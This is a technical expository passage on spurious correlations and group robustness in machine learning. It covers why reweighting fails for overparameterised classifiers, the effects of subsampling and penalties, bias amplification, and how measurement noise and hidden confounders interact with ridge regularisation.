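Once a model can separate the training classes, it can keep lowering the logistic loss by scaling up its outputs. At a large margin m the loss is close to exp(−m), so a weight of 86 turns it into

86·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − 4.5)).

The weight has the same effect as subtracting 4.5 from the margin. This matters when margins are around 3, but margins grow without limit as training continues, so a fixed difference of 4.5 becomes negligible.

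Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for linear models. Training these models on separable data leads to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest points. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to including it that many times in the data. Duplicates do not move the boundary, so reweighting leaves the classifier unchanged.

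When a small model cannot separate the classes, its margins stay finite, and errors on heavily weighted examples keep raising the loss.

### What it costs to memorise an example

This argument shows that a large reweighted model ends up at the max-margin classifier, but not that this classifier uses s. To study whether it does, Sagawa and colleagues used a linear model with the same kinds of input as the synthetic problem for whitening: one core input, one spurious input and N inputs of pure noise. The total variance of the noise inputs, T, does not depend on N. The label and the spurious attribute are again 1 or −1, and s has much less noise than x.

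When N is large, the noise inputs of any two examples are nearly at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise inputs to the coefficients therefore changes that example's margin and hardly any other. A linear model can memorise an example in this way.

Suppose the weights a on x and b on s give example i a margin m_i below the required 1. The noise coefficients have to supply the shortfall, 1 − m_i, and the cheapest way to do so adds (1 − m_i)²/T to the squared length of the coefficients. The max-margin classifier minimises the total,

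a² + b² + (1/T) Σ max(0, 1 − m_i)².

Each example counts once in this sum, whatever its weight in the original loss.

This calculation uses 3,000 examples and T = 1. The noise has variance 1 in x and 0 in s, and the attribute matches the label in 90 per cent of cases, a correlation of 0.8. A weight of 1 on s alone gives all 2,700 majority examples a margin of 1. The 300 minority examples have a margin of −1 and a shortfall of 2, so the squared length is 1 + 4·300 = 1,201. With a weight on x alone, the noise leaves many majority and minority examples short of a margin of 1. The best such weight, 0.68, gives an average squared shortfall of 0.46 and a squared length of about 1,390.

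The classifier that uses s therefore has a smaller squared length than the one that uses x. Doubling the number of majority examples would leave the squared length at 1,201 for the classifier that uses s, but nearly double it for the one that uses x. Sagawa and colleagues prove general versions of both statements. Some separating classifier that ignores x has a squared length of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/T, where n_min is the number of minority examples. Every separating classifier that ignores s has a squared length of at least a multiple of n/T.

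The max-margin classifier can mix x and s. This table gives the weights that minimise the formula above when the noise in x has variance 1, s has no noise, and n is much larger than T.

| Minority share | Weight on x | Weight on s | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0 | 16% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.36 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.68 | 58% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.84 | 79% |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.99 | over 99% |

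With enough data and no noise inputs, a reweighted logistic regression on x and s would have an error of 16 per cent in every row. The weights make the label and the attribute independent, so the best rule uses x alone.

An unweighted regression on the same two inputs does almost as badly as the max-margin classifier. With a 10 per cent minority, its worst-group error is 54 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the classifier. Because x is noisy here, s adds information, and using it cuts the average error from 16 to 7 per cent. Unweighted training therefore favours using s in a model of any size, which explains the poor results without weights.

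The classifier in this model favours s because using s leaves it fewer examples to memorise. The preference does not come from variance, the property that whitening equalises, since s has a lower variance than x (1 versus 2).

### The theorem and the simulations

Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues turns the comparison into a guarantee about all separating classifiers. It states that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 if N is large enough and

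- the minority share is at most 1/2001,
- there are at least 100 minority examples,
- the noise in x has a variance of at least 1,
- the noise in s has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100·n_maj)),
- T is at most n_maj/600².

Together these conditions require n_maj, the number of majority examples, to be at least 200,000. At that size, the noise in s may have a variance of at most 0.004 and T may be at most 0.56. The theorem does not give the required N. For comparison, it also shows that in the limit of unlimited data, with no noise in s, reweighted logistic regression without noise inputs has a worst-group error below 1/4 at a minority share of 1/2001.

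The theorem's constants are much stricter than the effect requires. In the table, the error already exceeds 2/3 with a 5 per cent minority, although that calculation assumes exactly perpendicular noise vectors and a very large sample. The theorem proves that the failure can happen, but simulations are more informative about when it does.

Sagawa and colleagues used 3,000 examples, each with 100 core and 100 spurious inputs, and varied the number of random features. In the standard setting, 10 per cent of examples were in the minority, and the noise variance was 100 in each core input and 1 in each spurious input. Averaging over the 100 inputs of each type reduces these variances to 1 and 0.01, close to the values used for the table. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5 per cent. The error of large models levelled off at about 55 per cent, near the 58 per cent in the table.

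When the researchers replaced the spurious inputs with pure noise, size no longer did harm, and a large model had the lowest worst-group error. They then varied two properties of the data:

- With equal numbers of majority and minority examples, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. As the majority share rose, the large models got worse, and the small ones did too.
- Making s less noisy relative to x hurt the large models but barely affected the small ones. Small models had the advantage only when the core inputs were at least as noisy as the spurious ones.

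Both results are consistent with the memorisation argument. A classifier that uses s has to memorise more examples when the minority is larger, and it has to memorise some majority examples as well when the spurious inputs are noisier.

Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation assumes s is less noisy than x. In other data, x might predict the label perfectly but only through a complicated rule that needs large coefficients. A preference for small coefficients could then lead the classifier to use s even if it had no examples to memorise.

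### Why a stronger penalty helps here

Raising the penalty λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 substantially lowered the worst-group error of the large reweighted networks on CelebA. The networks no longer fitted all the training data, and their average error rose. Large random-features models also had their lowest worst-group error with a strong penalty. Even so, small models still gave the best results on CelebA and the synthetic data.

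Bombari and Mondelli found the reverse in ridge regression with plenty of samples. Reliance on s was close to zero without a penalty and rose when they added one. Two differences explain why the penalty has opposite effects.

One is that a penalty limits memorising. Add λ‖w‖² to the reweighted loss in the linear model. At the minimum, the noise inputs contribute

T·q_i / (2λn_i)

to the margin of example i, where n_i is the size of its group and q_i is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. This contribution can never exceed T/(2λn_i). In a group of 150 examples with T = 1, the ceiling is 33 at λ = 0.0001 but only 0.03 at λ = 0.1. With the larger penalty the model cannot memorise its way out of an error, and the weight on s has to satisfy

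2λb = Σ (average of q_i·g_i·s_i in the group),

summed over the four groups. The two majority groups push b up and the two minority groups push it down, each group with equal weight regardless of its size. If the model relies on s, its errors are concentrated in the minority groups, and these pull b back towards zero.

The other difference is that reweighting removes the correlation between x and s. Ridge regression moves weight from x to s because the two are correlated. After reweighting, the four groups count equally and the correlation is zero, so shrinking the weight on x no longer moves any of it to s. Unweighted models lack this protection, and Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty left these models' worst-group error as high as before, or higher.

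### Subsampling and altered losses

Subsampling also balances the groups, by discarding examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4 per cent of the CelebA training data and 4.6 per cent of Waterbirds. On the reduced data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors. A large network trained on the CelebA subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The best reweighted model, the network of width 1, had corresponding errors of 25.6 and 11.3 per cent.

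Discarding majority examples changes the max-margin classifier, but reweighting them does not. In the linear model, discarding them produces the case in the first row of the table, where a classifier that used s would have to memorise half the examples.

Wang and colleagues avoided discarding over 95 per cent of the data by changing the loss. They attribute the failure of reweighting to the exponential tail of the logistic loss, so at large margins they replaced it with a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. With the exponential tail, a weight of 86 is equivalent to subtracting 4.5 from the margin. With 1/m, it is equivalent to dividing the margin by 86, which has the same relative effect at every margin. They prove that this change lets weights correct an imbalance between two classes on separable data. In their experiments, which included CelebA, the new loss improved test accuracy over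 reweighted logistic loss by as much as 9 per cent.

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) studied a loss that multiplies each example's output by a factor proportional to the size of its group in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. A minority example needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. With many more inputs than samples, the classifier fits target outputs inversely proportional to group size, so the majority's and minority's opposing effects on its reliance on s cancel. They prove that the worst-group error can approach zero at any degree of imbalance, using an exponential version of the loss. The proof requires the signal in x to be at least as strong as the signal in s, and the number of inputs to exceed roughly the square of the number of samples. Adding a constant to the output instead of multiplying it can fail for the same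 reason that weighting the examples does.

Subsampling is not always better than reweighting. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, examined linear classifiers with fewer inputs than samples, a common situation when a modeller retrains only the last layer of a network. They considered imbalanced classes rather than groups, with squared loss. Let π be the share of the minority class, r = (1 − π)/π the number of majority examples per minority example, and δ the number of inputs per sample. The minority weight that equalises the two error rates is

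r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ).

With unlimited data, the correct weight is r, the usual choice. With a minority of 20 per cent and one input for every five samples, r is 4 but the correct weight is 7. If each class mean lies at a distance of 2 from the origin, with noise of variance 1 in every direction, their formulas give an error of 5.5 per cent in both classes with a weight of 7 and 9.1 per cent with subsampling. Subsampling does worse because it leaves more inputs per example.

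The formula applies only when δ is below 2π. At higher values, no weight equalises the errors, and the minority class always does worse. Reweighting therefore becomes gradually less effective as the number of inputs per sample grows.

### Bias amplification with two groups in ridge regression

Worst-group error does not distinguish a group that is hard to predict from one that suffers by sharing a model with another group. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, separate the two by comparing a joint model with models trained on each group alone. Let R_k(f) be the expected squared error of model f on group k, not counting label noise. Write f₁ and f₂ for the separate models and f for the joint one. Then

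expected gap = |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|,
observed gap = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)|,
amplification = observed gap / expected gap.

Joint training amplifies bias if the ratio is above 1. Both groups can benefit from joint training even when the ratio is high. For example, if the separate models have errors of 0.30 and 0.32 and the joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.16, the ratio is 3. The ratio can also be very large because the expected gap is close to zero.

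The theory covers ridge regression on random projections of the inputs, which is a random-features model with no non-linear function. The number of projections sets the model's size. The two groups may differ in input covariance, true coefficients, label noise and number of examples. Subramonian and colleagues derive the limiting error for each group and show how the amplification ratio varies with the numbers of inputs and parameters per sample.

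Bias amplification occurs in their main map even though the groups are equally large, the penalty is almost zero, and there is no spurious correlation. Part of the pattern comes from the error peak that appears when the number of parameters equals the number of samples. Each separate model has only half the data, so its error peaks at 0.5 parameters per sample in the full dataset, while the joint model's error peaks at 1. When inputs outnumber samples, the ratio is therefore below 1 near the first peak and highest near the second. In still larger models, the ratio settles at a constant above 1, which is especially high when there are about as many inputs as samples.

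With 0.75 inputs per sample, models with more parameters than samples generally amplified bias, and smaller ones reduced it. A strong penalty or short training brought the ratio close to 1 at every size. Weakening the penalty increased the amplification in the large models. As with the reweighted classifiers, a penalty can therefore limit a harm that comes with larger models.

Joint training can also reduce the difference in error between groups. Subramonian and colleagues trained image networks on digits coloured red or green at random, with 5 per cent of the red labels and 25 per cent of the green ones flipped. Models trained separately on each colour differed widely in error because the green labels were noisier. A model trained on both colours learned from the cleaner red digits as well and had similar errors on both.

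Their analysis of minority groups adds inputs they call extraneous, which vary in group 2 but are always zero in group 1. For some ratios of inputs to samples, the joint model's error on group 2 stays above its error on group 1 however large the model becomes. The set-up suggests that this is because only predictions for group 2 depend on the coefficients of the extraneous inputs. Only examples from group 2 carry information about those coefficients, and adding parameters does not provide more of these examples.

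Subramonian and colleagues see this as support for Sagawa and colleagues, but the support is indirect because extraneous inputs are uncorrelated with the core inputs and so are not spurious features in the sense used here. The groups' errors differ even when there is no shortcut.

### Later tests of model size

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied how model size affects worst-group error when the modeller has no group labels and so cannot reweight the groups. They varied the depth and width of several image and language networks and trained them to convergence on Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two CelebA tasks. Larger models never had a clearly higher worst-group error. Among pre-trained networks, increasing depth from 18 to 152 layers lowered worst-group error by about 18 per cent on Waterbirds, and larger models also did better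 on MultiNLI. Networks trained from scratch did not get better or worse with size.

These results do not contradict the 2020 experiments, in which unweighted models performed poorly at every size. But they show that pre-training can make performance improve with model size where it would otherwise stay flat.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that a large network trained in the ordinary way can be corrected afterwards, either by retraining only its classification layer or by using a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious attribute. With such a correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error. This suggests that the earlier layers of a large network still contain usable information about the core feature, and that much of the error comes from how the last layer uses it. However, setting thresholds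 by attribute requires the user to know or estimate the attribute of each new case.

In theory, overparameterisation affects minority groups differently in regression and classification. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed two groups with the same input distribution but different true coefficients. In random-features regression without a penalty, adding features beyond the number of samples lowered the minority's error or left it unchanged. In plain linear regression with little label noise, having more inputs than samples could raise that error. In random-features classification, larger models helped the minority if the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was acute and harmed it if the angle was obtuse. The obtuse case resembles a shortcut that favours the wrong label for the minority, although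 the setup contains no separate spurious feature.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested pre-trained networks of 3.4 to 101 million parameters with methods that balance the classes rather than the groups. With a suitable method, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 per cent when the larger models fitted all the training data and by up to 40 per cent when they did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing model size either made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it, most severely on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity.

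The best way to balance the classes depended on whether the smallest group was in the smaller or the larger class. Upweighting or resampling the smaller class worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting of the few minority examples in the smaller class, which fits the memorisation argument. Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA, where the only very small group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Doing the same on Waterbirds hurt performance because it removed landbirds on water, a small group in the larger class.

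Experiments through 2024 do not show that larger models generally perform worse on small groups. The clearest harm occurs when a modeller upweights a small group and then trains a weakly penalised model until it fits every example. Large pre-trained models often do better than small ones, perhaps because their core features are less noisy and leave fewer examples to memorise. LaBonte and colleagues mention a favourable balance of noise as a possible reason why results on Waterbirds and CelebA keep improving with model size after those on CivilComments stop, but they leave the question open.

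## Regression when the core feature is noisy or a common cause is hidden

Noise in the core feature gave the max-margin classifier more examples to memorise. In regression, such noise puts weight on s even with unlimited data and nothing to memorise. Bombari and Mondelli start from the result that unpenalised least squares has zero average reliance on s, which holds only if the model receives x itself.

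Suppose instead that the model receives a reading x + u, where the measurement noise u has mean 0 and variance ν and is independent of everything else. The boat is blurred, say, while the water behind it is sharp. With a weight of a on the reading and b on s, the expected squared error is

E(g − ax − bs)² + νa².

The last term has the form of a ridge penalty, but it applies to the core feature alone. Minimising the sum gives

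weight on the reading = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ν − ρ²),
weight on s = νρ/(1 + ν − ρ²).

For ρ = 0.8 and ν = 0.6, the weights are 0.375 on the reading and 0.5 on s, and C is 0.4. With a noise-free core feature, no ridge penalty could raise C above 0.2 at this correlation. A modeller can set λ to zero, but ν is a property of the measurements, so collecting more of the same data does not change it.

The best linear rule that uses the reading alone has a loss of 0.625, and adding s lowers it to 0.475, so the weight on s is not a fitting error. However, the best weights depend on the correlation, and if ρ fell to 0, they would be 0.625 on the reading and 0 on s. A change in the correlation is therefore no longer a pure covariate shift, because it also changes the best rule.

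### When a ridge penalty lowers the weight on s

Now add an ordinary ridge penalty τ on both weights. (With unlimited data, τ equals λ.) The weight on s becomes

b = ρ(ν + τ) / ((1 + ν + τ)(1 + τ) − ρ²).

Its derivative with respect to τ has the same sign as

1 − ρ² − ν − (ν + τ)².

This expression falls as τ grows, so b either rises to a single peak and then declines, or declines from the start. Setting τ = 0 shows that it declines from the start when

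ν(1 + ν) > 1 − ρ².

For ρ = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.36, and the condition holds for ν above about 0.28. The table gives the weight on s.

| Noise variance ν | No penalty | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

A penalty of 0.2 raises the weight on s from 0 to 0.20 when the core feature is clean, but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42 when ν is 0.6. In the second case, the in-distribution loss rises only slightly, from 0.475 to 0.482.

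The reason for the reversal is visible in the ratio of the weight on s to the weight on the reading,

ρ(ν + τ)/(1 − ρ² + τ).

Under a very heavy penalty, each weight is proportional to that input's covariance with the label, which is 1 for the reading and 0.8 for s. The ratio of the weight on s to the weight on the reading therefore moves towards 0.8 as τ grows, whatever its starting point. It rises from 0 when the core feature is clean but falls from 1.33 when ν = 0.6, so in the noisy case the penalty reduces the relative reliance on s as well as shrinking the outputs. The ratio falls only if ν exceeds 1 − ρ² = 0.36. When ν is between 0.28 and 0.36, the weight on s declines, but the ratio still rises because the weight on the reading declines faster.

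The implicit penalty of an interpolating model works in the same direction. Suppose there are d pairs with ν = 0.6, and d equals the number of samples, so the model has twice as many inputs as samples. The condition on the trace from the section on interpolation then gives τ = √(1 + ν − ρ²), or 0.98, and a weight on s of 0.28, compared with 0.50 with unlimited data. Enough data reduced the weight on s to zero when x was clean, but here more data increases it.

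A modeller cannot tell from the training data which case applies. If all the variables are Gaussian, the data with ν = 0.6 look exactly like data in which the reading is free of noise and s has a real effect of 0.5 on the label, so the modeller can distinguish the two cases only with outside knowledge of ν.

### Group membership as the spurious feature

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, study the case in which s is membership of a group, coded 0 or 1. The true features x determine the label, and the model receives them with noise. With a single core feature whose true coefficient is 1, the weight on membership is

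(difference in mean x between the groups) · ν/(v + ν),

where v is the variance of x within groups. The running example fits this pattern, with v = 1 − ρ² and with ρ in place of the difference in means.

In the paper's illustration, the label equals x, which has mean 1 in the first group and 4 in the second, with variances of 0.5 and 1. The first group is twice as common as the second, and ν is 1. (The paper states the group sizes the other way round, but its arithmetic fits this version.) Least squares puts a weight of 0.4 on the reading and 1.8 on membership. Two people with the same x but from different groups get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average, although membership has no effect on the label.

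Leaving membership out, however, changes the weight on the reading to 8/11, and the model then underestimates the second group by 0.55 on average and overestimates the first by 0.27. Including membership brings both average errors to zero. Khani and Liang prove that this conflict between treating equal people equally and being right on average for each group persists even with infinite data and the same noise for everyone.

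If the groups later come to have the same mean, a model without group membership immediately stops favouring either group, but a model that uses it carries the old difference forward. If that model's training data consist of one batch from before the change and K equally large batches from after it, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(K + 1).

To test the theory, Khani and Liang added noise to three datasets covering crime rates in US communities, grades of law students and grades of secondary-school pupils. The weight on group membership grew with the noise where the groups had different means. It did not grow for law students grouped by sex, where the group means are nearly equal. The true rules in these data are probably not linear and the original features are already imperfect, so the agreement with the theory suggests that the mechanism does not depend on the exact model.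 In classification, Ye, Zou and Zhang found in *Freeze then Train* (2022) that networks learn core features well only when those features are less noisy than the spurious ones.

### Correcting for known noise

If ν is known, for example from repeated measurements, one can undo its effect. The noisy weights equal a fixed matrix, the reliability matrix, times the true weights. In the running example, this matrix turns (1, 0) into (0.375, 0.5), and applying its inverse restores the weight of 0 on s.

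*High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) combines this correction with ridge regression by placing the penalty on the corrected coefficients instead of the noisy ones. Its analysis shows that this can give a lower total error in the coefficients than correction alone. But after correction, as in the clean case, the penalty puts weight on s. With ν = 0.6 and unlimited data, a penalty of 0.2 on the corrected coefficients raises that weight from 0 to 0.30. A modeller who corrects for noise in order to avoid s should therefore keep the penalty small.

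### Hidden common causes

When the core feature is noisy, its true value x is a hidden confounder, a variable that influences the label, the reading and s but is not among the inputs. Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength*, give the example of education and income. More education may raise income, but the parents' socioeconomic status may affect both, and a regression of income on education mixes the two influences.

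The usual model has a hidden vector h of independent standard normal variables and a fixed matrix M:

x = Mh,
g = βᵀx + αᵀh + noise.

Every input in x may now have a causal effect, and there is no separate block s. The spurious part is a component of the coefficients. With unlimited data, least squares gives

β̃ = β + Γ, where Γ = Σ⁻¹Mα.

Here β is the effect of changing the inputs by intervention, and Γ is the part that comes from the hidden causes. For ordinary prediction β̃ is the right answer. For predicting what happens after someone sets the inputs by hand, β is. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, accordingly define two risks for a coefficient vector w. If the interventions follow the same distribution as the observed inputs, these are

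statistical risk = (w − β̃)ᵀΣ(w − β̃) + constant,
causal risk = (w − β)ᵀΣ(w − β) + constant.

### Why a penalty might help against confounding

*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) introduced the idea that ridge regression could reduce the causal risk. When least squares is fitted to a finite sample without confounding, the error in its coefficients depends on chance correlations between the inputs and the noise. When it is fitted to unlimited confounded data, the error is Γ, which depends on real correlations between the inputs and the hidden causes. Janzing proves that the two errors have the same distribution if the number of hidden causes equals the number of samples and M is as random as a data matrix. A penalty that reduces one error then also reduces the other. If the entries of β and the confounding term follow normal distributions centred on zero, the most probable β is a ridge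 solution with a penalty equal to the variance of the confounding divided by that of the causal coefficients.

Under these assumptions, Γ tends to be largest in directions where the inputs vary little. If the inputs had the running example's eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, the expected square of Γ would be nine times as large along the short axis as along the long one. Ridge shrinks coefficients most along the short axis, so it removes a larger share of Γ than of β.

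Cross-validation cannot choose this penalty, because the held-out cases contain the same confounding as the rest. Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr, instead estimates the confounding strength,

‖Γ‖² / (‖β‖² + ‖Γ‖²),

from how far the fitted coefficients lean towards low-variance directions. Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, had introduced this measure. The strength implies a length for β, and ConCorr picks the λ at which the ridge solution has that length.

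In simulations with 30 inputs and 1,000 samples, Janzing counted a run as a success when the relative error was clearly below that of both plain least squares and an all-zero vector. ConCorr with ridge succeeded in 69 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for cross-validated ridge. The simulated data followed the method's assumptions, so the simulations tested only the algorithm, not those assumptions.

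The results on real data are less decisive. In one experiment, a light sensor measured a screen showing a nine-pixel image, while two LEDs driven by the same random voltage disturbed both the camera and the sensor. ConCorr clearly improved on cross-validation in three of the nine cases where improvement was possible and made none worse. In another experiment, Janzing predicted red wine ratings from the wine's ingredients after deleting alcohol from the data to make it a hidden cause. The relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and to 0.35 with an absolute-value penalty. But an all-zero coefficient vector has a relative error of 0.5 by definition, so assuming that no ingredient has any effect would have achieved most of the ridge improvement.

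### Larger, smaller, negative and infinite penalties

Vankadara and colleagues calculate the best penalty in high dimension, for uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. They measure confounding by

ζ = Γᵀβ̃ / ‖β̃‖²,

which agrees with the earlier measure when β and Γ are at right angles but can also be negative or exceed 1.

With unlimited data the result takes one line. Ridge gives β̃/(1 + λ), and the multiple of β̃ closest to β is (1 − ζ)β̃. The two are equal when

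λ = ζ/(1 − ζ).

| Causal coefficients | ζ | Best λ for causal risk |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2β̃ | −1 | −0.5 |
| β = β̃ | 0 | 0 |
| β = β̃/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| β = β̃/10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| β at right angles to β̃ | 1 | infinite |

A negative penalty lengthens the coefficient vector, which helps when the hidden causes mask part of a real effect. With an infinite penalty, the estimated effect is zero whatever the data. For the noisy reading, β is zero because changing a reading by hand does not change the label, so this case belongs in the last row.

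For finite samples, let R = ‖β̃‖²/σ̃² be the signal-to-noise ratio, where σ̃² is the variance in the label that the inputs don't explain, and let γ be the number of inputs per sample. The best penalty for ordinary prediction is γ/R. Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best penalty for causal risk is larger than γ/R when ζ is positive, equal to it when ζ is zero, and smaller when ζ is negative. With two samples per input, R = 4 and ζ = 0.5, their formulas give a best penalty of about 1.2 for causal risk and 0.125 for prediction.

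The best causal penalty is zero or negative exactly when

−ζR ≥ γ·max(1, γ)/(1 − γ)².

At R = 4, this requires ζ ≤ −0.5 with two samples per input, and ζ ≤ −1 with two inputs per sample. It never happens when there are as many inputs as samples.

When ζ is positive, some explicit penalty always gives a lower causal risk than the minimum-norm interpolator, even when samples far outnumber inputs and prediction needs no penalty. If ζ exceeds one half, which happens when Γ is longer than β, the interpolator has a higher causal risk than a model that always predicts zero, at every ratio of inputs to samples.

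Ridge only shortens β̃ in this model, though, and does not separate causes from confounding. For example, if β = (1, 0) and Γ = (0, 1), then β̃ = (1, 1), ζ = 0.5 and the best penalty gives (0.5, 0.5). The squared error halves, but the non-causal input still has as much weight as the causal one.

### The independence assumption and its critics

Since ζ depends on the unknown β, applying the theorems to a dataset requires a further assumption. The standard one is the independence of causal mechanisms, which holds that how the inputs affect the label shares no information with how the hidden causes affect it. Vankadara and colleagues model this by drawing the directions of β and Γ independently at random. In high dimension, two such vectors are almost at right angles, so ζ lies between 0 and 1 and a larger penalty is the right choice.

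Rendsburg and colleagues point out that this assumption still does not identify β. It makes only single numbers, such as the confounding strength, predictable, and only in high dimension. Even the strength cannot be estimated if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because every direction then has the same variance. Vankadara and colleagues derive the best penalty for this same case, although they expect their proofs to extend to other covariances.

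The estimator that ConCorr uses also needs many more samples than inputs. Rendsburg and colleagues prove that otherwise it does not generally converge to the true strength. With two samples per input, for example, the average of the inverse eigenvalues is estimated at twice its true value. Their corrected version converges, but only when samples outnumber inputs, so it cannot be used for over-parameterised regression. Janzing warns that the result depends on the units of the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated, rescaling them all to variance 1 destroys the information that the method uses.

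A more serious objection is that the theory assumes at least as many hidden causes as inputs. In *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2018) acknowledge that their assumption about directions need not hold for a single hidden cause. When a few hidden causes each affect many inputs, the confounding lies in the high-variance directions instead, as *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (2018) explains.

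Suppose 100 inputs each equal one hidden cause plus independent noise, where the cause and each noise term have variance 1. The inputs' covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 101 in the direction where all inputs rise together, and 1 in every other direction. Γ lies entirely along the direction with eigenvalue 101. A ridge penalty of 1 removes 1 per cent of Γ but half of any causal coefficients in the other directions, so it makes the model relatively more confounded.

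The 2018 paper's remedy, the trim transform, caps the large singular values of the data matrix and applies the same transformation to the labels. In the example, reducing the eigenvalue of 101 to 1 cuts the variance that Γ contributes by a factor of 101, but cuts the contribution of a single causal input only by half. The method requires the true effects to involve few inputs, because an effect spread evenly over all of them would shrink along with Γ.

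Recent work extends this approach to non-linear models. *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (2025) and *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) transform the squared loss in this way before fitting decision trees. *Latent confounding in high-dimensional nonlinear models* (2025) covers problems with at least roughly as many inputs as samples and a bounded number of hidden causes. Under its conditions, the coefficient errors are of the same order as without confounding.

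*Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (Raykov, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates factors that capture the variation the inputs share, then either adjusts for that variation or shrinks the directions it dominates. The paper stresses that having many inputs does not by itself identify causal effects. In data on Alzheimer's disease, the estimated factors recovered much of the adjustment that direct measurements from spinal fluid provide. Factors that are too flexible reproduce the inputs and leave no variation from which to estimate an effect.

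### Penalties that create confounding

Even when every confounder is measured, a penalty can bias a causal estimate. *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) examines a regression that estimates the effect of one treatment while controlling for many confounders. To keep the estimate stable, an analyst may penalise the confounders' coefficients but not the treatment's. Shrinking the confounders' coefficients leaves some confounding uncontrolled, which biases the treatment's coefficient. The paper calls this regularization-induced confounding.

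In the running example, suppose s is a treatment with no true effect and x is the confounder. A penalty of ν on x alone gives s the weight νρ/(1 + ν − ρ²), the same formula as for measurement noise. A penalty of 0.6 produces an apparent effect of 0.5. Janzing's advice to penalise more for causal purposes than for prediction therefore does not apply to this design. Janzing presents it as a proposal for discussion that depends on an idealised model.

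Data from a second source can replace some of these assumptions. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses two environments whose data distributions differ, possibly because of hidden confounding. Its penalty moves the solution from the best average predictor towards one determined by the differences between the environments. Under additional conditions, this second solution is the causal coefficient vector. Cross-validation can set the penalty strength only because the environments differ.

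## Choosing the penalty when the correlation changes

A modeller with data from a single environment must choose λ without knowing how the correlation between x and s will change. In the running example with two samples per input (n = 4d), the penalty that predicts best on the training distribution lowers the loss at every test correlation, including a reversed one, even though it raises C from 0 to about 0.16. The rise in C is therefore not enough reason to choose a smaller penalty, or none, when the correlation may fall.

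### A lower C does not guarantee a lower loss

Bombari and Mondelli's lower bound for the error on hybrids, 2 − 2√(1 − C²), applies to the loss when the test correlation is zero. It assumes that the labels and the model's outputs on the hybrids have mean 0 and variance 1.

For small C, this bound is close to C², or 0.026 at C = 0.16. Ridge regression also violates the assumption about variance, because the penalty shrinks the outputs. Without that assumption, the argument gives a lower bound of C²/Var(g), or 0.02 in the running example. The actual loss at zero correlation is 0.54, so the bound explains very little of it. A model with a large C must have a sizeable loss on hybrids, but a model with a small C may have one too.

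In an appendix, Bombari and Mondelli plot the loss on hybrids next to C. The two follow similar trends in linear regression and in random-features models, on Gaussian data and on photographs of boats and trucks. All these runs use λ = 1 and vary only the data, for example by changing the variance of the spurious inputs or how much of that variance x leaves unexplained. In the running example, with unlimited data and τ = 0.6, raising the training correlation from 0.5 to 0.8 also raises both C, from 0.06 to 0.20, and the loss at zero correlation, from 0.44 to 0.56.

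These comparisons hold the penalty fixed. Changing λ on the same data also changes the random error in the weights, and C captures little of that error.

### The four parts of the shifted loss

Patil and colleagues derived a formula for the loss that includes this random error. Let the test data have input covariance Σ′, best linear coefficients θ′ and label noise σ′², while Σ, θ and σ² describe the training data. Define

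F = (1/n) tr[Σ′Σ(Σ + τI)⁻²] / (1 − (1/n) tr[Σ²(Σ + τI)⁻²]).

When the number of inputs grows in proportion to n, the test loss approaches the sum of four terms:

- bias: τ²θᵀ(Σ + τI)⁻¹(Σ′ + FΣ)(Σ + τI)⁻¹θ,
- variance: σ²F,
- shift bias: 2τθᵀ(Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ′(θ′ − θ),
- irreducible error: (θ′ − θ)ᵀΣ′(θ′ − θ) + σ′².

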